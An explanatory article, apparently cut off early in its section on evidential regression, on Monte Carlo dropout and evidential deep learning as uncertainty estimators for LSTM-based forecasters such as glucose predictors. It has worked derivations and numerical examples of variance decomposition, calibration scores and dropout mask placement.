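# Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning as uncertainty estimators for recurrent forecasting models

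## Recurrent forecasters and the two kinds of uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's output. Both work with recurrent forecasters, which read a sequence step by step into a hidden state, a vector that summarises the sequence so far, and predict later values from it. An ordinary recurrent forecaster outputs one number for each future time, with no estimate of how far off that number might be. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the forecast many times, each time with a different random pattern of units switched off (a dropout mask), and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. Evidential deep learning runs the network once to output the parameters of a distribution over possible forecast distributions.

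The spread of a forecast's likely errors matters when predicting blood glucose. A level below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycaemia, which can lead to convulsions and coma. Suppose a forecaster predicts 75 mg/dL for half an hour from now. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the chance of a level below 70 is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 15, the chance is about 37%, which is reason to eat something. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, built both Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning into forecasters for 25 people with type 1 diabetes.

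### From a window of readings to a forecast

The input is a three-hour window of 36 readings taken five minutes apart. Each reading $x_t$ holds four numbers: glucose, mealtime insulin dose, carbohydrates eaten, and one further signal such as heart rate. The output is the glucose level at each of the next six five-minute marks.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries two vectors from each reading to the next: the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$ that acts as longer-lived memory. Here each has 128 entries. Both normally start at zero, and at every reading the network updates them with the same equations, given here in the standard form of *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021):

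$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + R_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate content)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
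\end{aligned}
$$

The function sig maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$ contain the 68,096 weights that training adjusts. A forget gate near 1 keeps an entry of the cell state, and a gate near 0 erases it. Content written at the first reading passes through 35 forget gates by the last reading, so a gate held at 0.99 preserves 70% of it and a gate held at 0.9 preserves 2.5%. The last equation keeps every entry of $h_t$ between −1 and 1, however extreme the readings.

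After the 36th reading, the network keeps only $h_{36}$. A layer of 64 units and a final linear layer turn the 128 numbers in $h_{36}$ into six glucose values at once. Other designs predict one step at a time. In *An Uncertainty-Aware ED-LSTM for Probabilistic Suffix Prediction* (Mustroph, Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma, 2025), for instance, one LSTM passes its last hidden and cell states to a second LSTM, which takes each event it predicts as its next input.

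A GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell state and uses a single update gate $z_t$ to control both how much of the old state it forgets and how much new content it writes, so that $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot \tilde h_t$. The candidate state is $\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$, where the reset gate $r_t$ scales the old state. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, compared the GRU with the LSTM on music and speech and could not determine which was better. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested eight variants of the LSTM over 5,400 training runs and found none significantly better than the standard one. Neither study measured uncertainty, so their results show similarity only in predictive performance.

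Training usually minimises the mean squared error between forecast and outcome. The forecast that minimises this error is the average of the outcomes that follow a given window, so the network estimates that average. Its output does not show how widely the outcomes scatter around the average, or how well the training data determine the average.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Those two omissions correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases,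 but only the question about the word can be answered in advance, by checking a dictionary. In the glucose example, sensor error and unrecorded snacks contribute aleatoric uncertainty. A training set with very few hours of hard exercise contributes epistemic uncertainty about forecasts made during exercise.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argued that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model in that setting. They added that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs outside the training data, a limitation that matters a good deal for forecasting.

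The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. If the glucose data lack a carbohydrate column, much of the rise after a meal is noise to the network. Including the column makes the rise partly predictable, but the network then needs more data to learn how carbohydrates act. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features generally tend to lower aleatoric and raise epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also warn that if the process behind the data can change without notice, assessing uncertainty becomes difficult and perhaps impossible. A new sensor or a new patient may be such a change.

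### Splitting the variance

A short piece of probability turns the distinction into two numbers. Let $y$ be the future glucose value and $x$ the window. Instead of one set of weights, consider a distribution over plausible sets of weights $w$. Each set predicts a mean $\mu(w)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(w)$ for $y$. By the definition of variance, the average of $y^2$ under one set of weights is $\sigma^2(w) + \mu(w)^2$. Averaging over the sets of weights gives

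$$
E[y^2] = E_w[\sigma^2(w)] + E_w[\mu(w)^2], \qquad E[y] = E_w[\mu(w)].
$$

Subtracting the square of $E[y]$ from $E[y^2]$ leaves the total variance of $y$:

$$
\operatorname{Var}[y] = \underbrace{E_w[\sigma^2(w)]}_{\text{mean of the predicted variances}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w[\mu(w)]}_{\text{variance of the predicted means}}
$$

This is the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) identifies the mean of the predicted variances with aleatoric uncertainty, since this mean excludes uncertainty about the weights. The paper identifies the variance of the predicted means with epistemic uncertainty, since this variance excludes the noise and should shrink as data accumulate.

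Take three sampled sets of weights and one window:

| Sample | Predicted mean (mg/dL) | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 64 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 132 | 136 |
| Average | 120 | 100 |

The aleatoric part is the average variance, 100. The means differ from their average by −12, 0 and 12, so the epistemic part, their variance, is (144 + 0 + 144)/3 = 96. The total variance is 196, which gives a standard deviation of 14 mg/dL. This is less than the sum of the two parts' standard deviations, 10 and 9.8, because only the variances add. If the forecast distribution is roughly a bell curve, a 90% interval runs from 97 to 143. An interval based only on the spread of the means would run from 104 to 136, which is too narrow for the observed value because it leaves out the noise.

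Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples from dropout masks, while an evidential network computes both parts of the uncertainty by formula from a single set of outputs. Depeweg and colleagues show that separating the two parts can help. They drew 750 points in three clusters from a curve whose noise was strongest in the middle cluster, where data were plentiful. The epistemic part identified the sparse regions between the clusters, but total uncertainty did not. Choosing new points to label by the epistemic part instead of total uncertainty gave better predictions on two of three test problems and about the same on the third. The problems were small and artificial, the networks were not recurrent, and the study used entropy, another measure of spread, instead of variance.

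### How researchers score an uncertainty estimate

Ordinary test data contain only one outcome for each forecast, so researchers cannot compare an estimated uncertainty with the true one. They rely on several indirect measures instead.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Calibration means that stated and observed frequencies agree, so that 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. Tan and McBeth compute coverage at many stated levels and average the absolute gaps to get the mean calibration error. If intervals stated at 50%, 80% and 90% contain 40%, 68% and 79% of outcomes, the gaps are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11 and the error is 0.11. Because the gaps are absolute, intervals that are too wide can score the same as intervals that are too narrow. Coverage is also an average over all forecasts. If a fifth of the forecasts follow meals, a model's 90% intervals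 could contain 62% of outcomes after meals and 97% at other times, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

Negative log-likelihood scores each forecast by the probability density it gave to the value that occurred. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ it is

$$
-\log p(y) = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi ,
$$

and lower is better. With a mean of 120 and an outcome of 140, a standard deviation of 14 scores 4.58 and one of 9.8 scores 5.28. With an outcome of 122 the order reverses, 3.57 against 3.22. The measure thus penalises both false confidence and needless width, and on average the true distribution scores best, a property that makes it a proper scoring rule. Kendall and Gal also train networks on this formula, with one output that predicts the mean and another that predicts the variance. The variance output serves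 as a noise output: it estimates how noisy the data are for each input. The training data need no variance labels, because the errors themselves show where the variance should be large.

The continuous ranked probability score is another proper scoring rule. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$, the predicted probability of a value at or below $t$, with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

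$$
\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\bigr)^2\,dt .
$$

The continuous ranked probability score has the same units as the forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. If the outcome is 140 mg/dL, a single-number forecast of 120 scores 20 mg/dL, while a Gaussian forecast with mean 120 and standard deviation 14 scores about 13. One very large error raises this score far less than it raises the negative log-likelihood.

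Rank correlation measures only whether larger uncertainties accompany larger errors. The usual version, Spearman's, correlates the ranks of the uncertainties with the ranks of the absolute errors. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten does not change the correlation, so a badly calibrated model can score well. Even perfect uncertainties would not give a correlation of 1, because an outcome can fall near the centre of a wide distribution by chance.

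AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates unseen inputs (sequences unlike those in the training data) from familiar ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unseen input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Coverage, calibration error, negative log-likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score all evaluate the forecast distribution of the observed value, so they test total predictive uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that such scores cannot isolate the epistemic part because the forecast distribution has already averaged over it. For example, the probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Similarly, a Gaussian forecast with variance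 196 gets the same score whether the model splits the variance into 100 and 96 or into 190 and 6. Rank correlation can compare either part with the forecast errors, but those errors contain noise, so a good noise estimate can produce a high correlation by itself. Only AUROC can test the epistemic part alone, and only when the researcher uses that part as the score.

Even that is a proxy, partly because researchers dispute what epistemic uncertainty is. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted definition. One tradition equates it with the spread of a model's own plausible predictions, which the variance of the predicted means measures. Another equates it with the model's avoidable error. The two differ when a network is too simple for its data, because its samples can agree closely on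 a wrong forecast. Wizgall and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty through expected loss. They also point out that detecting unseen inputs does not show that an epistemic estimate is correct, and that a correct estimate may not detect them.

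## Monte Carlo dropout in a recurrent network

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, the software sets each unit to zero with a fixed probability $p$, which stops the network from relying heavily on any one unit. Ordinarily it switches dropout off for prediction, and the trained network gives one fixed forecast per input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on and treating the variation between forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. The procedure has four steps:

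1. Train the network with dropout. For each training window, draw a mask $z$ with one entry per unit, where $z_k = 0$ with probability $p$ and $z_k = 1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Multiply each unit by its entry, compute the loss and adjust the weights.
2. To make a forecast, fix the weights, draw a new mask, run the window through the network and record the output $\hat y_1$.
3. Repeat with new masks to collect $T$ outputs.
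4. Take the mean of the outputs as the forecast and their standard deviation as the dropout spread.

Dividing the surviving units by $1-p$ keeps each unit's average equal to its value without dropout. Each mask entry therefore has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$.

Suppose five passes over one glucose window give 112, 118, 121, 123 and 126 mg/dL. The forecast is their mean, 120 mg/dL. The squared deviations from the mean average 22.8, and the dropout spread is the square root of that, 4.8 mg/dL.

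More passes make the estimate of the spread steadier, but they do not reduce the spread. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2T}$ for $T$ passes, which is 10% for 50 passes, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so that a forecast takes no longer than usual. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a device with limited resources may have to run them one after another. That could well apply to a wearable glucose monitor.

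The method is appealing because anyone who has already trained a forecaster with dropout can apply steps 2 to 4 without changing or retraining the network.

### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout's random masks can be used to estimate uncertainty because dropout training already approximates Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the network's weights and uses the training data $D$ to update it to a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$. The forecast distribution is then an average over all possible weights, weighted by their posterior probability. For a neural network, nobody can compute this posterior exactly.

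Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ when $w$ comes from $q$. Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, set out the next step clearly. Bayes' theorem gives $p(w\mid D) = p(D\mid w)\,p(w)/p(D)$, and substituting this into the divergence yields

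$$
\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w\mid D)\bigr) = \log p(D) - E_q[\log p(D\mid w)] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(w)\bigr).
$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, so minimising the divergence means making the data probable under weights drawn from $q$ while keeping $q$ near the prior.

Dropout corresponds to a particular choice of $q$. Let $m_k$ be the learned values of the weights leading out of unit $k$. A draw from $q$ sets these weights to $m_k$ with probability $1-p$ and to zero with probability $p$, which has the same effect as dropping the unit. (The factor $1/(1-p)$ can be absorbed into $m_k$.) The derivation replaces each of the two values with a narrow Gaussian centered on it so that the divergence can be computed.

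Now suppose that the outcomes scatter around the network's output with a constant noise variance $1/\tau$. The term $E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]$ then becomes a sum of squared errors, and a single random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it. The divergence from a Gaussian prior becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared weights. After division by $N\tau$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, the quantity to minimise is

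$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tfrac12 (y_n - \hat y_n)^2 \;+\; \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}\sum_k \|m_k\|^2 ,
$$

where $l$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. This is the ordinary dropout training loss with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Someone who trains with dropout and weight decay has thus been doing variational inference all along, and each mask at prediction time is a draw from the approximate posterior.

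The total predictive variance in this derivation is the variance of the $T$ outputs plus the constant $1/\tau$. If $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the weight decay, matching it to the penalty above gives

$$
\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-p)\,l^2}.
$$

This constant grows with the number of training examples. With $l = 1$, $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, it is 0.25 for 1,000 examples and 2.5 for 10,000. If a modeller collects ten times as much data but leaves the weight decay and the prior unchanged, they implicitly assume that the data are ten times as noisy. To keep the noise variance fixed, they must reduce the weight decay in proportion to $1/N$.

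Gal and Ghahramani describe the result as a mathematical equivalence between a dropout network and an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* claims the same equivalence for networks of any depth, provided that dropout comes before every weight layer, a condition many recurrent forecasters do not meet. The derivation also finds the best weights $m_k$ only for a given $p$. It does not provide a way to choose $p$, and most of the later criticism starts from this omission.

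### Where the masks act in a recurrent network

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so a modeller has to decide whether the dropout mask should change between steps. For some years, the common advice was not to apply dropout to the recurrent connections. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, cite an earlier claim that recurrence amplifies the noise from dropout and so hurts learning. They therefore applied dropout only to the inputs and outputs of each LSTM layer, with a new mask at each step.

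Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the variational argument to derive a different rule. A draw from $q$ is one complete set of weight matrices, and a recurrent network applies the same matrices at every step, so the same units must stay off for the whole sequence. In the LSTM, $z_x \odot x_t$ replaces $x_t$ and $z_h \odot h_{t-1}$ replaces $h_{t-1}$ in all four gate and candidate equations. Each pass uses the same two masks for all 36 readings, and the next pass draws new ones.

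The four equations can share these masks, or each can have its own. Sharing speeds up computation, but Gal and Ghahramani report slightly worse results with it. They tested the held mask on language modelling and sentiment analysis. On the Penn Treebank, a standard dataset for testing next-word prediction, it beat the best previous result for a single model. These experiments show that the held mask is a good defence against overfitting, but next-word accuracy does not show whether the spread is a good measure of uncertainty.

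Fresh masks have no comparable interpretation. They give the network a different weight matrix at every reading, so a pass no longer represents one plausible model. They also change the size of the spread. Suppose that a cell state simply adds up one input signal, and that each of the 36 readings contributes equally to a total effect of 12 mg/dL on the forecast. A mask with $p = 0.1$ acts on that signal:

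- With a held mask, all 36 contributions survive or vanish together. The variance is $0.111 \times 12^2 = 16$, and the spread is 4 mg/dL.
- With fresh masks, each contribution of a third of a unit varies independently. The variance is $36 \times 0.111 \times (1/3)^2 = 0.44$, and the spread is 0.67 mg/dL.

Two programs with the same trained weights and the same $p$ can therefore produce uncertainty estimates that differ by a factor of six. A paper that gives the dropout rate but not how masks are treated over time omits essential information.

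Masking the cell state raises a separate problem because an LSTM stores its long-term memory there. With a fresh mask at each step and $p = 0.1$, an entry written at the first reading survives all 35 later steps with probability $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) identifies this loss of information and proposes a form of dropout that avoids it. The paper reports better results than Gal and Ghahramani's method in almost all of its comparisons, but these again test dropout as a defence against overfitting. Masking $h_{t-1}$ does less damage because the cell state still passes between steps unmasked.

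The simplest option is to apply dropout only after the recurrent layer. Sapkota and colleagues do this in models that forecast how buildings move in earthquakes and storms. They call the model a variational LSTM, but its dropout, at a rate of 20%, sits only at the fully connected layer that follows 200 LSTM units. Every pass therefore computes the same hidden states and differs only in how it turns them into a forecast. In variational terms, the model treats all the recurrent weights as known. If the LSTM represents an unusual sequence badly, every pass starts from the same bad representation. The advantage of this approach is speed, because a program can run the LSTM once and repeat only the last layer.

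Atila and Spence (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, took an intermediate approach to a similar engineering problem. Their network stacks several LSTM layers and applies masks to the hidden states passed from one layer to the next. Each mask stays fixed over time, and the recurrent connections within a layer have no masks. Pérez Orozco, Abbati and Roberts (2018), in *MOrdReD*, used the full method in a general forecasting model, with masks fixed over all the recurrent steps. The table compares these choices with those of Mustroph and colleagues.

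| Study | Placement of masks | $p$ | Passes | Source of the data noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez Orozco and colleagues | Recurrent layers, held over time | 0.25, 0.35 or 0.5, chosen on validation data | 100 | Probabilities over up to 300 value ranges |
| Mustroph and colleagues | Held while reading the input, redrawn at each forecast step | 0.1 | 1,000 | Noise output |
| Atila and Spence | Between LSTM layers, held over time | Learned | 50 | Noise output |
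| Sapkota and colleagues | Final fully connected layer | 0.2 | 100 | None |

All four papers describe their method as Monte Carlo dropout, but their spreads are not comparable because they apply dropout to different parts of the network and at different rates.

### Adding the data noise

The dropout spread measures only disagreement between masks. In the original derivation, the data noise is a constant $1/\tau$ for every input, and a program that computes only the standard deviation of the outputs omits it. The resulting uncertainty estimate for a network trained on squared error without a noise output therefore includes no data noise.

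This omission can make intervals much too narrow. For the forecast of 120 mg/dL with a dropout spread of 4.8, a 90% interval based on that spread runs from 112 to 128. If real readings scatter around the right forecast with a standard deviation of 10, this interval will contain only about 57% of them, even when 120 is the right forecast.

Kendall and Gal combined dropout with a noise output to account for the missing aleatoric uncertainty. Each pass then gives a mean and a noise variance. The law of total variance applies with masks in place of sampled sets of weights, so the average noise variance is the aleatoric part and the squared dropout spread is the epistemic part. If the noise variance is 100 in every pass, the example above has a total variance of 122.8, and its 90% interval widens to 102–138.

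In practice the network usually outputs the logarithm of the variance, $v = \log \sigma^2$, and training minimises $\tfrac12\bigl[e^{-v}(y-\mu)^2 + v\bigr]$. This keeps the variance positive and avoids division by numbers close to zero. Mustroph and colleagues use this form. Examples with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean under this loss, so the network can assign difficult examples a large variance instead of fitting them well. Atila and Spence use a reweighted version of the loss.

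Adding the two parts counts the dropout variance twice. Training fits the noise output to errors made with dropout on, which include the effect of the masks. If the true noise variance is 100 and the masks add a variance of 23, the best value for the noise output is about 123, assuming that it varies little between masks. Adding the dropout variance again at prediction time gives 146 instead of the correct 123. The error is small when the noise variance is much larger than the dropout variance. When the dropout variance is large, the intervals are too wide and the aleatoric part includes some of the epistemic part.

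The two engineering studies treat the noise differently, though both train on computer simulations, which always give the same output for the same input. Sapkota and colleagues let the noise variance in the derivation go to zero. This is defensible for noiseless simulations, and they say that a user with sensor data can choose a non-zero variance instead. The aleatoric uncertainty in their paper's subtitle refers to random ground motions and material properties, which they feed to the network as inputs. Zero variance does make the Bayesian interpretation harder to defend, because without noise a true posterior includes only weights that reproduce the training data exactly, and a network with a fifth of its final-layer inputs switched off will generally fail to do so. It also removes the weight decay, because the penalty is proportional to the noise variance.

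Atila and Spence keep the noise output even though their simulations contain no noise. They interpret it as the error that remains because the network cannot represent the true system perfectly. This interpretation is fair, since any noise output fits the size of the errors that the mean output leaves behind, whatever their cause. They tested their networks on two steel buildings, with 40 and 37 storeys, using 200 simulated earthquakes for each. Across earthquakes, peak variance had a moderate positive correlation with peak error for all three network designs. But they used the total variance, so the result does not show how much the dropout part contributed. Strong shaking may also increase both the errors and the variance, which would produce a correlation even if the network had no information about its own reliability.

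### What the dropout spread measures

A single layer is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose that dropout acts on the activations $a_1,\dots,a_K$ just before a final linear layer with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. One pass gives

$$
\hat y = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k a_k z_k .
$$

Every $z_k$ has mean 1, so the average forecast equals the forecast without dropout. The mask entries are independent with variance $p/(1-p)$, so the variances of the terms add:

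$$
\operatorname{Var}[\hat y] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k a_k)^2 .
$$

If four units have contributions $w_k a_k$ of 1.0, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, and $b = 0$, the mean forecast is 1.4. The squared contributions sum to 1.56, and with $p = 0.2$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.25. The variance is therefore 0.39, and the dropout spread, its square root, is 0.62. A network of this kind needs no sampling, because the formula gives the value that the passes would converge to.

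So the dropout spread measures the size of the individual contributions, which is only indirectly related to uncertainty. At $p = 0.2$, contributions of 5 and −5 produce a variance of 12.5, even though they cancel in the forecast. Two contributions of 0.1 produce a variance of 0.005, even if the input is unlike any in the training data. When the activations are entries of an LSTM's hidden state, each lies between −1 and 1, so the variance cannot exceed $p/(1-p)$ times the sum of the squared weights.

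The dropout rate matters a great deal. For the same four contributions:

| $p$ | $p/(1-p)$ | Variance | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.25 |

At fixed weights, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine and the standard deviation by three for every input. Changing $p$ at prediction time can therefore improve calibration, but it cannot change how forecasts rank by uncertainty, so rank correlation and AUROC stay the same.

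The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. It can affect the spread only by changing the weights and activations, and the training loss shows how weak that influence may be. For one example, the squared error averaged over masks is

$$
E_z\bigl[(y-\hat y)^2\bigr] = (y - \bar y)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k a_k)^2 ,
$$

where $\bar y$ is the forecast without dropout. Training with dropout thus penalises the spread directly, and this penalty applies to each example. When the loss is an average over examples, more data do not make the penalty any weaker or stronger. If someone doubled the training set with new data that had the same distribution of inputs and outcomes, the best weights would stay the same (at a fixed weight decay), and so would the spread. A Bayesian posterior would narrow.

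When dropout acts earlier in the network, the formula holds only approximately, for small disturbances. The contribution $w_k a_k$ gives way to the activation times the forecast's sensitivity to it. Write $s_{k,t}$ for this product for unit $k$ at reading $t$. Then

$$
\operatorname{Var}[\hat y] \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_t s_{k,t}\Bigr)^2 \ \text{(held mask)}, \qquad
\operatorname{Var}[\hat y] \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k\sum_t s_{k,t}^2 \ \text{(fresh masks)}.
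$$

A held mask gives a larger spread than fresh masks when a unit pushes the forecast in the same direction throughout the window, as in the example with 36 equal contributions. If the unit's effects alternate in sign, they partly cancel under a held mask, and fresh masks can give the larger spread. Both formulas for the spread depend on activations, sensitivities and $p$, but not on the number of similar training examples.

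### The dispute over whether the method is Bayesian

Ian Osband pointed out in 2016 that a dropout distribution with a fixed $p$ need not concentrate as observations accumulate, as a posterior should. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected some details of Osband's calculation and extended it. They analysed a single linear layer in which all $K$ weights converge to the same value, and found that the variance depends on how the dropout rate interacts with $K$.

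If $K$ units with activation 1 learn a single target $y$, the formulas above show that the loss averaged over masks is smallest when the contributions sum to $y/(1 + p/((1-p)K))$, slightly below the target. With $p = 0.1$, the dropout spread is 2.9% of $y$ for 128 units and 1.5% for 512. These figures are the same after ten training examples as after ten million. Quadrupling the layer's width therefore halves the reported uncertainty, although the data are the same and the forecast barely changes.

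Retraining at a different $p$ slightly reduces the effect of the dropout rate, because the penalty shrinks the weights. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by 6.1 with four units and by 8.9 with 128 units, instead of by nine.

Experiments with larger networks have also found the method sensitive to such settings, though mostly in classification and without recurrence. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that $p = 0.1$ worked best on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but performed badly on the much larger ImageNet, where the researchers had to use 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that the uncertainty estimates were unstable with respect to the dropout rate, the length of training and the number of weights.

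One response is to tune $p$. Pérez Orozco and colleagues chose it on validation data, together with the number of units and the weight decay. This can work well if the criterion rewards good uncertainty estimates, as negative log-likelihood on held-out data does, but the criterion is often accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18% and settled on 12.5%. A rate that prevents overfitting does not necessarily give a spread of the right size. Even a well-chosen rate sets only the overall scale of the spread, averaged over the validation data. Tuning is useful as calibration by trial and error, but it does not make the spread a measure of how much the network has learned about a given input.

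The other reply is to learn $p$ during training. Gradient descent cannot adjust the probability of an all-or-nothing event directly. Concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced in 2017, replaces the zeros and ones of the mask with values that lie very close to 0 or 1 and vary smoothly with $p$. The loss also needs a term that the standard derivation can ignore when $p$ is fixed. For a layer with $K$ units, the divergence from the prior includes $-K\,H(p)$, where

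$$
H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)
$$

is the entropy of one mask entry, a measure of its randomness. The entropy term favours values of $p$ near one half. The errors favour smaller values, because dropping units usually makes forecasts worse. In the loss per example, the entropy term carries a factor of $1/N$, so it loses influence as data accumulate and the learned $p$ falls. This restores some of the dependence on data that Osband found missing. It does so through one rate for a whole layer, however, so plentiful data on quiet nights would also reduce the spread for forecasts during exercise.

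Atila and Spence learn their dropout rates in this way. They describe their loss as the negative log-likelihood and mention no entropy term. Without that term, training would tend to push $p$ towards zero, and the dropout spread with it. They do not report the learned rates, which would show whether this happened. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) also learns a dropout probability, using a likelihood loss that balances the predicted standard deviation against the squared errors.

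Neither reply answers the objections that Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) raise in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* about the form of the distribution. They argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original one. On test problems with a known exact solution, they find that dropout's forecast distribution gives zero probability to the true model. They also argue that the distribution's many separate peaks, supposedly a strength of the method, are an artefact of its design and absent from the true posterior.

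In the four-unit example, there are only 16 masks, and at $p = 0.2$ every possible output is a multiple of 0.25. The most likely mask keeps all four units and gives 1.75, with probability 0.41. No mask produces the mean forecast of 1.4, even if that is the correct value. For the same linear layer, an exact Bayesian analysis with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise would give a distribution with a single smooth peak.

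Defenders of Monte Carlo dropout can argue that every variational approximation has the wrong shape to some degree, and that a forecaster with hundreds of units has so many possible masks that its outputs form a nearly continuous distribution. This defense is reasonable for the mean and variance of a forecast, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the spread is correct because the method is Bayesian, so the spread needs the same empirical testing as any other heuristic.

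In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from the posterior to 15, 50 and 150 points from a noisy curve. If dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, the three should behave similarly. But the dropout spread stayed almost constant across the input range, while the other two methods gave higher uncertainty where data were missing. This held for four random starting points. The dropout spread also grew with the noise in the data, so it did not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

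These were small feed-forward networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and $p = 0.15$, and the researchers call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, a one-dimensional curve is about the easiest test of the claimed equivalence.

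## The evidential output layer

Evidential regression replaces repeated sampling with extra outputs. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) trained a network to output the parameters of a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of each outcome. The network uses no dropout masks at prediction time, so the same input gives the same forecast and uncertainty estimate.

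In a recurrent forecaster, only the last layer has to change. Tan and McBeth keep the LSTM and the 64-unit layer of their glucose network and widen the final layer from six outputs to 24, so that each of the six forecast times has its own $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This adds 1,170 weights to a network of about 77,000.

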